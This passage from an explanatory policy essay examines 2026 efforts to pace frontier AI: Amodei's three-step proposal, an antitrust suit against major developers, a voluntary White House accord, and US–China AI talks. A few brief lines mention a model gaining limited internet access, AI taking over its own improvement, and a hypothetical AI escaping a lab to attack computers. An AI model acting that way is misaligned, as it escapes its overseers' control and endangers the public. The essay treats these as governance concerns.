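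The episode is also evidence about the balance of power between governments and AI companies. A few phone calls from technology leaders apparently helped stop an order they disliked, but within two weeks of signing a weaker one, the government took a leading company's best products off the market. The executive branch gained more control over releases, although ownership of the companies did not change.

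### A slowdown among competitors

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. The companies face a cooperation problem like that of the two men in the boat. Any one company could stop, but it would lose customers to the others, so it may prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first.

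On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

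Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces what customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives expressed similar opinions in public.

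The suit has some basis in economics. Developers who agree to slow down, like cement makers who fix prices, give up competition that benefits their customers. Whether the agreement is good for everyone else depends on how much danger it prevents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best, even if its chief executive were sincere.

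Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. They may have had different measures in mind, so they could both be right. A company does not need a rival's consent to admit evaluators or to pause its own training, as OpenAI did from 20 September to 1 October after one of its models gained limited internet access. A joint limit on progress is legally much riskier. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

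Even with a waiver, the companies would have to check on one another. A company that secretly worked at twice the agreed pace would gain a year's lead if nobody noticed for a year, but only a month's if evaluators inside the company noticed within a month. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators by November. This is the company's own account, and one company's evaluators can't tell it what its rivals are doing.

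On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Amodei says that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By contrast, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might reveal whether a company has kept its safety promises, but no one has set a limit on the pace of progress, so audits cannot enforce one.

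In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would bind companies that do not trust one another without their needing a private agreement. The subscribers who sued say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Karpf's worry would remain if the leading company had too much say in the law.

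### What the United States and China have agreed

An American law would not slow down developers in China. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but the written results were more modest than some of their leaders described.

After a summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that he gave no details. According to China's official account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released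 after the talks contained this agreement. The leaders may still have made this agreement, but neither government can easily hold the other to it.

| Proposed agreement | Legal permission | Verification | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies limit their pace together | In doubt without a waiver or a law | Begun at Anthropic, but not required of its rivals | Weak, because slowing down may favour the leader |
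| Companies keep the White House accord | Not a serious obstacle, since each can act alone | Audits, but only voluntary ones | Customers and rivals must rely on each company's promise |
| The US and China limit their pace | The governments can grant it themselves | No published way to check | Weak, because each fears that the other will get ahead |

An incident channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other much. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, both governments would want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. This is mostly a coordination problem, which reliable information helps to solve. Limiting the pace of development is a harder problem because each side could gain by secretly breaking the limit. Amodei's plan also makes such a limit less attractive to China, because he wants the United States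 to keep its lead and its export controls while it negotiates.
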